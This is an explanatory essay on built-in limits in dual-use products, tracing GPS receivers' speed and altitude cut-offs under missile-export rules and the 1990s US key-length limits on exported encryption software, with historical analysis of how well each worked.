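# Built-in limits on dual-use products, from GPS receivers to AI

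## What a built-in limit is and how to judge one

A built-in limit is a restriction that a product enforces by itself, whoever owns it. Many GPS receivers have one. Around 2010, a hobbyist named Jonathan sent a balloon carrying a GPS receiver into the upper atmosphere, and the receiver stopped giving its position at around 18,000 metres, according to *Sending a Balloon Into Near Space*, a post by the electronics shop SparkFun. The cut-off exists to keep GPS out of intercontinental missiles, according to Society of Robots' *High Altitude Balloon Tutorial*. Jonathan wrote in the comments under SparkFun's post that the chip's maker thought the receiver should have kept working at a balloon's low speed. He had apparently found a bug, and the maker sent him corrected software.

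A GPS receiver is a dual-use product, meaning it has civilian uses but can also serve military, criminal or other harmful purposes. Export law uses the term more narrowly. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) defines dual-use items as civilian goods, software or technology with possible military uses. The wider sense suits built-in limits better, because some colour copiers block banknotes even though copiers have little or no military value.

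### Three places to put a restriction

A government worried about the harmful uses of a product can restrict who may buy it, what the buyer agrees to do with it, or what the product can do.

Restrictions on buyers are the most familiar kind of control. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from certain countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Agreements with users date back to at least the 1980s, when American rules required a firm to get a written assurance before sending certain technical data abroad. The recipient had to promise not to pass the data on to forbidden destinations, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), by the National Academies, which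 advise the US government on science.

A rule about who may buy a product works only if the seller knows who the buyer is, and it becomes much less effective after the first resale. A customer's promise about how they will use the product leaves its full capability available to honest customers, but somebody has to notice when a customer breaks the promise. A built-in limit requires no background checks or inspections and stays with the product when it is resold, but it restricts every user, including those under no suspicion.

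Promises and built-in limits can both serve as use-based restrictions, which let people have a technology but forbid or block certain uses of it. The two can also be combined. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) suggested ways to sell powerful computers abroad at tolerable risk. Buyers would promise not to misuse the machines, and sellers would also use "technical end-use controls," including software that would run only on a few particular machines, remote monitoring, and a "shut off" mechanism to punish misuse.

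### Measure, compare, act, resist

A built-in limit has to measure something, compare the measurement with a rule, act on the result, and resist attempts to change any of this.

Trimble's *Legal information* (2026), a notice for some of the American company's positioning receivers, describes most of the steps by which a built-in limit works. The receiver computes its own speed and altitude, as it would for any user, and the software compares them with limits of 600 metres per second and 18,000 metres. If either reading is higher, the receiver stops giving out satellite measurements and positions. Its GPS subsystem then resets and all logging stops until "the COCOM situation clears".

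Resistance to alteration is harder to see and depends on where the check sits. In a receiver like Jonathan's, the check is part of the firmware, the software stored inside the device, so anyone who can replace the firmware can change the limit. His chip's maker did so legitimately, with one new version of the firmware. A check wired into a chip's circuits is harder to change, and a check on a computer that never leaves the maker's building is harder still.

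Limits also differ in what triggers them. A threshold limit acts when a measured number passes a set value. The number may be speed, altitude or the length in bits of an encryption key, which American rules capped in exported software in the 1990s. A recognition limit acts when the product recognises a particular object, content or task, as when a copier detects a banknote and stops.

A threshold is easy to write into a regulation, and an outsider with a test bench can check it. But the number is only a proxy for the harm, and may be a poor one. Recognition targets the harmful thing directly, but it needs a detector, and detectors make mistakes. A banknote detector misses some real notes and blocks some harmless pictures, and someone has to update it when a new note comes out. A limit can also combine the two approaches. The 1991 subpanel imagined monitoring a hospital's administrative mainframe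 for large numerical calculations, which hospital paperwork does not need, so the monitor would measure a quantity in order to recognise a task.

### Export lists, CoCom and Wassenaar

The limits on GPS receivers and on encryption both grew out of export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The numbers used in those limits came from the export control lists.

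In 1987 the American list of dual-use goods ran to 128 pages and 240 entries, according to the National Academies. Some entries were deliberately vague, to cover new products that nobody had thought of yet. Others defined a product by its performance. One covered pulse modulators, devices that deliver electricity in short bursts, if their peak power exceeded 20 megawatts or a pulse lasted less than 0.1 microseconds. Under such an entry, two modulators may come off the same production line and look identical, but only one needs a licence.

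There were broadly two kinds of licence. A general licence was a standing permission, so exporters who had checked that its conditions applied could ship the goods without asking anyone. A validated licence required an application and typically allowed the exporter to send a stated quantity to a single recipient over two years. Weapons came under separate, stricter rules. The State Department had to approve each transaction, and foreign customers needed its written approval before reselling.

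No country could make such a system work alone, at least once other countries could build the same things. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) describes its purpose as "technology denial" to the Soviet bloc. It traces CoCom's long life to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to stop trying to match the Warsaw Pact in numbers and rely on better weapons, which required keeping the better technology from the other side. CoCom was not based on a treaty. It kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods, and the United States controlled many other items by itself.

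After the Cold War the 17 members agreed to close the committee, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists under their own national laws until a successor was ready. In July 1996, 33 states, including Russia, founded that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes it as a voluntary arrangement with 42 members that does not target any particular bloc and, unlike CoCom, does not let members veto one another's exports. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that its control lists bind members politically but not legally. Each state puts the lists into effect through its own law.

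Any member can still block a change to the lists because decisions require consensus. Russia has blocked several additions, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting their own controls. The arrangement continues to operate. South Korea took over the chair of its plenary in January 2026, and in September 2026 the EU updated its dual-use list to match decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups had made the year before. A Trimble notice from July 2026 uses the phrase "the COCOM situation", which refers to a committee that closed in 1994.

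### Why a maker would rather sell a weaker product

A manufacturer whose product crosses a listed threshold can apply for export licences or change the product. Licensing was slow and risky. The National Academies report that a firm applying for its first distribution licence, which allowed repeated sales through approved foreign dealers, might wait months. Fines of up to $100,000 per violation applied even to unintentional breaches, and the Commerce Department could bar a company from exporting anything. For wilful violations, individuals faced up to ten years in prison, and companies faced fines of $1 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever was greater.

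Without a built-in limit on speed and altitude, a GPS receiver would come under the arms-export rules, and selling it abroad would be "a huge pain", in the words of Society of Robots. Adding the limit takes a few lines of firmware and loses the maker only the few customers who want to navigate at missile speeds in the stratosphere. For a small electronic module that thousands of strangers will buy, including the limit is clearly the better choice.

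This bargain has side effects. Making one version for the whole world is cheaper than making two, so the export rule also affects people who export nothing, such as Jonathan, who flew his balloon over Arizona. Makers also have a reason to set limits stricter than the rule requires, since annoying a few balloonists is a smaller risk than breaking export law. According to Society of Robots, the rule concerns receivers that work above 18 kilometres and above 515 metres per second at the same time, yet some units shut down when either figure is passed. And since makers aim to stay off the list, they have little reason to spend money on stopping a determined tamperer unless the rule requires it. This is an inference from their incentives, but it may explain why some limits are easy to remove.

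### Six questions to ask of any limit

Six questions help to distinguish built-in limits that work from those that mostly inconvenience innocent users. The 1991 subpanel encountered nearly all of these questions when it considered computers. Its recommendations deserve some caution because its members cared a great deal about American competitiveness and spoke for themselves rather than for the larger panel they served, but their account of the practical problems holds up well.

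One test of a limit is whether the quantity it measures separates harmful uses from lawful ones. Speed and altitude together do this fairly well, because hardly anything except rockets flies that high and that fast. Altitude alone does it badly, as the balloon showed. Computing speed may be worse than either. The subpanel worried about "diversion-in-place", for example a supercomputer at a weather research centre that also runs military programs. The machine is equally fast in both jobs, so a limit on speed cannot separate them.

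The next question is who can alter the check after the product is sold. The National Academies subpanel thought supercomputers were relatively easy to protect because they were heavy and few in number, kept internal records of their users, and depended on the manufacturer for years of maintenance. Software is harder to protect because it is easy to hide and copy, and a single copy in the wrong hands is enough to defeat the protection. A software limit has the same weakness, because one skilled person can remove it and everyone else can use the result.

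A limit also binds only the makers who come under the rule, so judging one means asking whether others sell the same thing without it. The trade calls this foreign availability, and in 1969 Congress first recommended that licensing officials take it into account. The subpanel proposed a test for products that had become too common to control. It listed eight signs, including a million units produced, a price under $25,000 and suppliers in at least two countries outside CoCom. A product that showed six of them was a commodity and "inherently uncontrollable". Personal computers built on Intel's 80286 chip qualified easily. The subpanel thought the official procedure for judging foreign availability worked poorly, partly because nobody had settled what terms such as "sufficient quantity" meant and each agency interpreted them to suit itself.

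Another test is whether the number keeps its meaning as technology improves. In 1991 American supercomputer controls began at 100 million calculations per second, and experts expected desktop machines to pass that figure within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, which no agency could manage. The subpanel wanted a moving threshold, perhaps one that covered only the most powerful few per cent of machines at any time. The GPS figures have aged better, at least in this respect, because a missile needs about as much speed to cross an ocean now as it did in 1949. Caps on key length age quickly. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, but a capped key stays the same length while attackers' computers get faster.

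The harm that built-in limits do to lawful users ranges from minor, such as a lost balloon track, to serious, such as a weakened encryption key, which is as weak against a thief as against the intelligence agency that wanted it weak. In 1991 the subpanel already saw rising commercial demand for encryption devices and complained that the arms-export rules were holding American suppliers back against foreign ones. Such harm is hard to total because it falls in small amounts on a great many people, and it is hard to compare with the benefit, which consists of things that did not happen.

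The last question is whether anyone can update or withdraw the limit cleanly. For licensing rules, the subpanel suggested a "sunset", under which controls on a product would lapse automatically unless an agency objected, after perhaps ten years for a machine costing a million dollars or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less. A built-in limit is harder to change, because changing the law does nothing to the devices people already have. Trimble's notice gives the speed limit as 600 metres per second in its July 2026 release, and another version puts it at 1,000 knots, about 514 metres per second. A receiver keeps applying the figure in its firmware until someone installs new firmware. Easy updates would solve that problem, but they make it harder to control who can alter the check, since a maker who leaves a way to lift the limit has to keep everyone else from using it.

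## Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers, to 2013

A GPS receiver needs no extra sensor to enforce a limit on its speed and altitude, because it has to work out both anyway. Each satellite broadcasts a precise time signal. The receiver compares this with its own clock and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix its position if the clock were perfect, but receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite and solve for the three coordinates and the clock's error together. Speed comes from the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when its source and the receiver move towards or away from each other. The civilian signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, so a receiver heading straight for a satellite at 514 metres per second picks up about 2,700 extra waves every second. The shifts from several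 satellites together give the velocity in three dimensions.

### A definition with two numbers in it

Makers added such limits so that their receivers would fall outside the American definition of arms.

The definition is in the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of goods covered by the arms-export rules. GPS receivers appear in Category XV of the 2008 edition, which mostly concerns spacecraft (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008). A receiver belongs on the list if it was designed for military use or has any one of four features. Three of these are the ability to decrypt the military GPS signal, an antenna that can blank out jamming, and a design meant for unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The remaining feature, in Category XV(c)(2), is the reason for the built-in limit. It covers receivers designed to produce results "above 60,000 feet altitude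 and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater", which is 18,288 metres and about 514 metres per second. The Commerce Department regulates all other GPS equipment under much lighter rules.

The division of responsibility between the two departments became clearer in 1991, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study the White House commissioned from the research institute RAND. That year the Commerce Department revised its rules to keep strict controls on military receivers but allow civilian ones, which were far more numerous, to be exported without restrictions. Pace and colleagues thought the change had helped American firms sell overseas.

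The two numbers match those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven states founded in 1987. Its handbook, MTCR (2017), describes it as an informal and voluntary association of countries that coordinate export licences to slow the spread of systems able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The main items on the members' shared list, known as the annex, are rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The annex also covers parts for such systems, including satellite navigation receivers that work at more than 515 metres per second and above 18 kilometres.

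Section 121.16 of the American arms rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), reproduces the parts of the annex that overlap with the Munitions List. It puts a cross-reference to Category XV next to the two GPS figures. Other members copied the same text. South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry, in *Declaration of Certain Missile Technology and Related Items as Controlled Goods* (2002), reprinted the annex as it stood in October 1999, with the same two figures joined by "and".

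The American clause was broader than the annex in one respect. The annex covers only receivers "designed or modified" for use in the listed missiles and aircraft, although it defines that phrase loosely enough to include equipment that also has other uses. Category XV(c)(2) has no such condition. Even a general-purpose circuit board came under the arms rules if its maker had designed it to work at those speeds and altitudes, so makers of ordinary receivers had to take the clause into account.

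The name "CoCom limit", used by balloonists and in manuals, is therefore probably wrong. CoCom did shape the Commerce Department's list, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994) amended that list to match CoCom's last changes. But the 1991 Commerce entry for GPS that Pace and colleagues cite concerns receivers with an anti-jamming antenna. The speed and height figures are in the missile annex and the Munitions List. None of these lists includes a reason for the numbers or the name of whoever proposed them, so CoCom may have had some part, but "missile-regime limit" fits the documents better. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a notice from a maker of tracking radios, attributes the limit to the Commerce Department, although the clause was on the State Department's list.

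### How "and" became "or"

The clause covered receivers that kept working above 18,000 metres and 514 metres per second at the same time. To stay off the list, a maker only had to shut the receiver down when it passed both limits at once. Shutting it down above 514 metres per second at any height would also have been enough, and the receiver would still have worked on balloons. A third option was to shut it down above 18,000 metres at any speed. Many makers were stricter than any of these and shut the receiver down when it passed either limit.

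The Trimble Copernicus, a small receiver module that Raveon used, worked this way, with limits of 1,000 knots and 18,000 metres. In 2010 a contributor to a mailing list for hobbyists who collect precise clocks complained that many vendors had "chosen OR instead of AND" (in the same thread as Smith, 2010, *More from the obsolete gps file*).

This logic may also explain why the Trimble notice from the previous section gives a speed limit of 600 metres per second, which is higher than the clause allows. A receiver that always stops working at 18,000 metres never produces results in the forbidden region, whatever its speed limit.

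The table applies both readings to four kinds of craft, using typical heights and speeds. The ballistic missile, with a range of 600 kilometres, is an example from Pace and colleagues.

| Craft | Height | Speed | Receiver that stops when it passes both figures | Receiver that stops when it passes either figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather balloon | up to about 32,000 m | tens of m/s | keeps working | stops above 18,000 m |
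| Satellite in low orbit | about 500,000 m | about 7,600 m/s | stops | stops |
| Short-range ballistic missile | up to about 150,000 m | about 2,400 m/s when the engine cuts out | stops on the way up | stops sooner on the way up |
| Subsonic cruise missile | usually below 1,000 m | about 250 m/s | keeps working | keeps working |

Only the balloon gets a different result from the two readings. Makers who chose "or" shut out a group of harmless users and gained no protection against the ballistic missile, which exceeds both limits, or the cruise missile, which exceeds neither. The "or" reading would help only against a missile flying low at more than about one and a half times the speed of sound, where an "or" receiver would stop working and an "and" receiver would not. No maker seems to have given this as a reason for choosing "or".

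The likelier reasons are convenience and caution. Another contributor to the 2010 thread, who was looking for a receiver to fly on a weather balloon, thought most units stopped working at 65,535 feet, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. He saw little reason for anyone to write code for greater heights when so few customers would need it and an export rule stood in the way.

### Balloons, satellites and American buyers

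The same contributor said that some units worked above 60,000 feet and others did not, and that balloonists had to find a suitable one by trial and error. Someone had put up a web page listing which receivers worked. Smith's club, the Vienna Wireless Society in Virginia, had already found one. On 1 May 2010 one of its balloons carried a Garmin GPS-18 to 35,900 metres, and Smith reported that this model worked at such heights.

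Scientists had similar trouble, though not necessarily for the same reason. *An open source toolkit for the tracking, termination and recovery* (Clark, Funk and colleagues, 2019) describes a tracking beacon that flew on more than 20 balloons, typically to 32,000 metres. The team had unspecified problems with the GPS receiver in their first version and none after they switched to a model from the Swiss firm u-blox. The new receiver had a setting for airborne use, and Raveon likewise told customers to switch its transponder to an "AIR" mode for flying. Such settings adjust the software for a particular kind of motion, so a receiver in the wrong mode could also lose its position in flight for reasons unconnected with export law.

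How much the limit affects a balloonist depends on the flight. An ordinary weather balloon climbs, bursts and comes down within a few hours. Its owner loses the track above 18,000 metres, but a receiver that recovers below that height can still lead the owner to the landing place. Clark and colleagues built their beacon for an astronomical telescope that was due to hang under a NASA balloon for up to 100 days, mostly over the ocean. A receiver with the "or" limit would have been useless for nearly the whole flight.

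Satellites exceed both limits, so they need a receiver without them. American buyers could easily get one, because export rules do not apply to domestic sales. In *Export laws don't just affect crypto*, a message to a mailing list for advocates of strong encryption, Green (1996) quoted the data sheet of a two-pound receiver that worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots as standard. The small print listed higher altitudes and speeds of up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour (about 12,900 metres per second) as options "available in the U.S." That speed is well above that of any satellite in low orbit. Green concluded that customers inside the United States could buy whatever they liked and called the export laws silly.

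A satellite builder outside the United States needed permission to buy a receiver without the limits. This was perhaps less of a burden than it seems, since the 2008 Munitions List also covered nearly all spacecraft, including research satellites, and anyone importing American satellite parts already had to deal with the State Department. The missile rules in section 121.16 also allowed receivers to be exported as part of a satellite. Once a maker sells versions without the limits in the United States, however, only ordinary export law stops a buyer from carrying one out of the country.

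### What GPS could do for a missile

The limit makes sense only if satellite navigation would help a ballistic missile. Some analysts in the early 1990s thought it would help a great deal, and one suggestion was that GPS could make Scuds ten times as accurate. The Scud B, a Soviet missile with roots in the German V-2, had spread to many developing countries. Pace and colleagues tested the idea on the Scud and on the No Dong 1, a larger North Korean missile based on it.

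They began by listing the errors that make a Scud miss at its full range of 300 kilometres. Along the line of flight, the largest errors came from wind and air density during re-entry (440 metres) and imprecise engine shutdown (400 metres). The gyroscopes, accelerometers and alignment contributed about 100 metres each. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest dominate the total. Half of all Scuds would land within 730 metres of the target, a distance known as the circular error probable.

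GPS can correct errors in the launch position and in the instruments, but not those caused by wind during re-entry or an engine that shuts down a little late. Removing every error that GPS can correct reduces the 730 metres to about 580, an improvement of 20 per cent. For the No Dong, at a range of 1,000 kilometres, it reduces 1,850 metres to about 1,400, or 25 per cent. Pace and colleagues judged that this had no appreciable effect. A missile that misses by half a kilometre is still a weapon for hitting cities. Their calculation also favoured a larger improvement, since it assumed that GPS would remove every navigation error from the powered part of the flight.

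Better missiles would gain more from GPS. Pace and colleagues also considered a hypothetical missile carrying 500 kilograms over 600 kilometres, with a separating warhead and precise engine control. Its range is roughly V² sin(2γ)/g, where V is the speed at engine shutdown, γ the angle of climb and g the acceleration of gravity. At 2,400 metres per second and 45 degrees, an error of one metre per second in V moves the point of impact by about 500 metres. Receivers using the civilian GPS signal of the time could measure speed to within about 0.3 metres per second. With GPS, the missile's circular error probable would fall from 600 metres to about 215.

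The built-in limit would matter most in this case. Hard acceleration disturbs a receiver's measurements, so Pace and colleagues recommended taking the GPS reading after the engine shut down, while the missile coasted upwards. It would then be moving at more than four times the permitted speed, and an ordinary commercial receiver would have stopped working. Pace and colleagues thought the improvements in engine control and re-entry needed for such a missile might be out of reach for many developing nations for some time.

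GPS would also make intercontinental missiles more accurate, because a small error in speed causes a large miss over a long flight. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, an error of one metre per second at engine shutdown causes a miss of about 1,900 metres, which GPS could cut to a third. But the Soviet Union had built its nuclear forces without GPS, and a new nuclear power aiming a few warheads at cities would not need such accuracy.

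### The weapon under the threshold

Cruise missiles worried Pace and colleagues more. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, usually low and slower than sound, and needs an accurate position throughout its flight. Without outside help it relies on gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose errors build up with time. A cheap set that drifts by ten degrees an hour becomes less accurate than GPS almost at once. At one degree an hour this takes about two minutes, or roughly 30 kilometres of flight at 250 metres per second, and at a tenth of a degree an hour it takes ten minutes. American law restricted exports of the most accurate of these sets, and the one-degree set was about the best that a developing country could legally buy. A civilian GPS receiver, which does not drift, therefore supplied much of the accuracy that the controls on gyroscopes were meant to withhold.

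Cruise missiles carrying 125 kilograms of explosive and guided by the civilian GPS signal had a good chance of damaging large fixed targets such as ports, airfields and warehouses. Small hardened buildings required better accuracy, and most mobile targets were safe because the attacker could not find them. An error of 100 metres hardly mattered for biological weapons. In 1995, Pace and colleagues rated the threat from hostile uses of GPS as minor but expected GPS-guided cruise missiles to become the most significant such threat. They called GPS "a facilitator, not a driver" of missile proliferation, since a country still needed airframes, engines, warheads and intelligence about targets.

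A limit of 514 metres per second and 18,000 metres does not stop a receiver from guiding a weapon of this kind. The Munitions List separately covered receivers designed for unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and a note extended this to receivers for smaller military ones. But this control depended on what a receiver was designed for. A receiver designed for fishing boats was not covered, though it would work in a cruise missile without alteration, much as commercial receivers later did in drones.

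### Selective availability

The United States also limited GPS in a way that did affect cruise missiles. The satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everybody else. Under a policy called selective availability, the Defense Department deliberately made the open signal less accurate. According to the RAND study's summary, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (1995), positions were accurate to about 100 metres for civilian users and 20 metres or better for military users.

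Selective availability restricted the signal rather than the product, so it was not a built-in limit. It therefore reached every receiver in the world, including those from makers unaware of the Munitions List, and the operator could switch it on or off. It also degraded the service for every civilian user all the time, while the speed and altitude limit affected almost nobody.

That difference in reach gave many people a reason to get round it, and they did so lawfully. In differential GPS, a ground station at a precisely known position compares that position with the one GPS gives and broadcasts the difference. Nearby receivers apply the correction and get accuracy of 5 to 10 metres or better. Private firms sold such corrections, and the Coast Guard was planning its own service for ships and the Federal Aviation Administration one for aircraft. Both services would remove an error that the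 Defense Department was adding. The department objected to wide-area corrections, and the argument continued through the first half of the 1990s.

The Defense Department turned selective availability off during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991 and again for the operation in Haiti in 1994, although it was supposed to be most useful in war. One difficulty was that American troops were using civilian receivers, probably tens of thousands of them, and the degraded signal would have reduced the accuracy of these as well as the enemy's. Pace and colleagues found that the policy gave some protection to small hardened targets and almost none to large ones, and that it barely affected Scuds, whose errors came mostly from other sources. They advised keeping it as an option for the time being but doubted its long-term value, partly because it encouraged others to build rival satellite systems. The United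 States ended the policy in 2000.

The speed and altitude limit never faced this kind of pressure. Surveyors, sailors and airlines all wanted better accuracy and would pay for it, so an industry grew up to supply it. Hardly anyone outside the space business wanted to navigate at 514 metres per second in the stratosphere. The limit lasted mainly because few people had a reason to defeat it, so its survival is little evidence of how hard it would have been to defeat.

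### Whether it was worth having

The strongest argument for the limit is that it did little harm to lawful trade. It cost makers almost nothing, and the lawful users it obstructed were mostly balloonists and foreign satellite builders. It also gave officials a simple threshold below which receivers could be traded freely. By 1995 the civilian market for GPS was about three times the size of the military one, and the industry expected annual sales of $8.5 billion by 2000. Controls on every receiver would have damaged that market much more than a cap that almost no customers reached.

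The market also helped the limit work at first. In the early 1990s American firms led the receiver business, and Japanese firms were among their chief rivals. Both countries had helped to found the missile regime, so a buyer who wanted an unrestricted receiver had few places to buy one. A foreign customer who asked an American maker for one would have needed a licence, and officials would have learned from the application who was interested. That information may have been as useful as the shutdown itself, though its value is hard to measure.

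However, no published account describes a missile that failed because the limit shut down its receiver, or a programme that ended because it could not get an unrestricted one. This proves little, because states do not advertise their missile failures and intelligence agencies seldom explain their successes. The RAND figures are better evidence, and they suggest that the limit had a small effect. Scuds gained little from GPS, cruise missiles gained a lot but stayed under the threshold, and the missiles that the limit could have hindered required engineering that few of the countries of concern had.

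A country with that engineering might also have been able to make its own receiver. Pace and colleagues described the technology behind GPS as relatively simple and warned that the United States could not count on keeping a monopoly of precise positioning. The limit could help only against a state that was good enough at rocketry to benefit from GPS but unable to build, buy or smuggle a receiver without the cut-off. Such states may have existed for some years, and the limit imposed so little burden that it did not need to delay many of them to be worthwhile. Much of that burden fell on balloonists, and it was avoidable, because the rule required receivers to stop working only when they exceeded both the speed and altitude limits.

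## Key-length limits on exported encryption, 1992 to 2000

American officials enforced a maximum key length for exported encryption during the same years as the speed and altitude limit in GPS receivers. Both were threshold limits, but while the GPS limit inconvenienced a few balloonists, the encryption limit weakened the browsers and office software of people all over the world, including many in the United States.

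### How much a bit is worth

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, a string of bits that the sender and recipient share and keep secret. Anyone who intercepts the message can try every possible key until one produces readable text, an attack called exhaustive search. Against a well-designed cipher, no other attack is much better. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key, which American buyers could already get in the mid-1990s, has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many as a 40-bit key.

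In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered a 40-bit key with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The machine tested about 830,000 keys per second. It found the right one after eight days and would have needed 15 to test them all. At the same speed, testing every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years.

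The committee assumed that the computing speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling offsets one bit of key length, so searching for a key becomes about 1,000 times easier every 15 years.

The export rules also limited public keys to 512 bits, which is not much stronger than a 40-bit secret key. Two computers that have never been in contact usually agree on a secret key using public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the key's owner can unlock it. An attacker can break the common form of public-key encryption by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key, so public keys must be much longer than secret keys. The committee thought that a public key of about 1,024 bits was suitable for protecting a 56-bit secret key.

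### The agreement of 1992

Until 1983 every export of encryption from the United States needed its own State Department licence, because encryption was on the Munitions List. The best-known civilian cipher was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. According to the National Research Council, IBM's original design had 128-bit keys and the final version had 56-bit keys. Americans could use DES freely, but makers usually had to apply for a licence to sell it abroad for keeping messages secret.

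In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed on a quicker route to export. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's list, where a single review was enough, if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys. Any public key that protected the secret key could have at most 512 bits. The program also had to prevent users and other programs from changing the encryption method or key length. The GPS clause had no condition against tampering.

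The State Department checked each product by sending the maker some test data and a random key. The maker encrypted the data and sent back the result, and if it matched the known answer, the product qualified. This test could confirm that the maker had implemented the approved cipher correctly, but not how hard the key-length limit would be to remove. To reduce the risk of someone removing it, officials usually released only a program's object code, which computers run and people find hard to edit, and kept the readable source code on the Munitions List.

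The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number probably came from political bargaining. Many outsiders assumed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on licences, would approve only encryption it could easily break. The committee pointed out that, by this reasoning, no key length that officials approved could satisfy users.

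The key-length limit did not apply to programs that only checked identities or detected tampering, since they did not conceal information. Products meant solely for banking or money transactions were also exempt, because officials agreed that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. This second exemption restricted products by use, and it later became the model for a much more elaborate use-based restriction.

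### How makers met the rule

Netscape, the leading browser maker of the time, sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. The version on its website had 40-bit encryption, because people abroad could download it. Downloading was so much easier that the 40-bit version became far more common, even among Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many would not.

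Writing code for two key lengths cost little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions was expensive, and about half of American firms' information technology sales were to foreign customers. Many firms therefore made one product that would pass the export review. The committee concluded that this had weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it.

The rule also changed how programmers built their products. Officials claimed control even over programs that contained no encryption if they had an interface that let users add it, because a foreign customer might replace an approved module with a stronger one. One large maker told the committee that it hesitated to divide its software into modules, a standard good practice, because it feared that even a hidden internal connection would fail the review. Distributors of Kerberos, which verifies the identity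 of network users, removed its encryption code, although the rules exempted such products.

It was also unclear what counted as an export. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that someone could lawfully post encryption software on the internet if the file's name changed every few minutes. A notice displaying the current name would have to say that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

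The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protocol protected web pages carrying passwords and card numbers. Netscape designed it so that software with strong encryption could work with software with weak encryption. At the start of a connection, the browser listed the combinations of ciphers it supported, and the server chose one. Some combinations were labelled as export modes. In SSL version 2, an export mode created a 128-bit key and then sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, which left 40 secret. The unencrypted bits differed from one connection to the next, so an attacker could not prepare one table of all the 40-bit keys and reuse it. In version 3, a server whose public key was longer than 512 bits generated a temporary 512-bit key for export browsers.

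Websites had good reason to leave the weak modes on. *Introduction to SSL*, a technical guide, warned administrators that a server that refused them would shut out nearly everyone using a browser from outside North America. The modes stayed in widely used software long after the rule ended and caused serious security flaws in 2015 and 2016.

From January 1996, the international edition of the office program Lotus Notes encrypted messages with 64-bit keys. It also encrypted 24 bits of each key with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached them to the message. The NSA could decrypt those bits and had to search for only the remaining 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which is about 16.8 million times more work. This addressed the common objection that a key weak enough for a spy agency to break is also weak enough for a thief. But a thief who obtained the NSA's private key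 would have had the same advantage over every message, and foreign customers disliked the arrangement when they learned of it. In 1997 Swedish newspapers caused an outcry by reporting that the country's parliament and tax authority were using the international edition.

### Strong encryption for approved institutions

By 1997 banks wanted to serve foreign customers online, but those customers had browsers limited to 40-bit keys. On 24 June that year Netscape and Microsoft both announced that the Commerce Department had approved a solution, which became known by Microsoft's name for it, server-gated cryptography.

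Exported browsers already contained 128-bit ciphers, which the makers had switched off, according to the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*, a page for its computing staff and students. Netscape told international users of its latest browser that they would not need a new copy to use them, in an announcement that Glenn (1997), in *Netscape, 128-bit export*, forwarded to a mailing list. A digital certificate, an electronic document in which a trusted company vouches for a website's identity, unlocked the ciphers. The browser first connected in the ordinary weak mode and read the site's certificate. If the certificate carried a special marker and came from an issuer on the browser's built-in list, the browser renegotiated the connection with 128-bit keys. Otherwise, the session generally stayed at 40 bits (Microsoft, 1997).

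The government could therefore let the strong ciphers leave the country while still deciding which websites could use them. VeriSign, the American company that issued the certificates, got its licence after the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation reviewed the plan, according to a news report circulated in *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs* (Farber, 1997). At first, the certificates were available only to financial institutions, for servers anywhere, and to American companies, for servers inside the United States. VeriSign checked that each applicant existed, had the right to its web address and already had the government's permission.

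The government chose banks because SSL protects data only between the customer and the website, which then decrypts it. Investigators could therefore ask a bank what its customer had done. Microsoft noted that the law required banks to keep transaction records, and that banks had consistently handed them over in response to lawful requests. For this reason the government did not insist on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key for the authorities.

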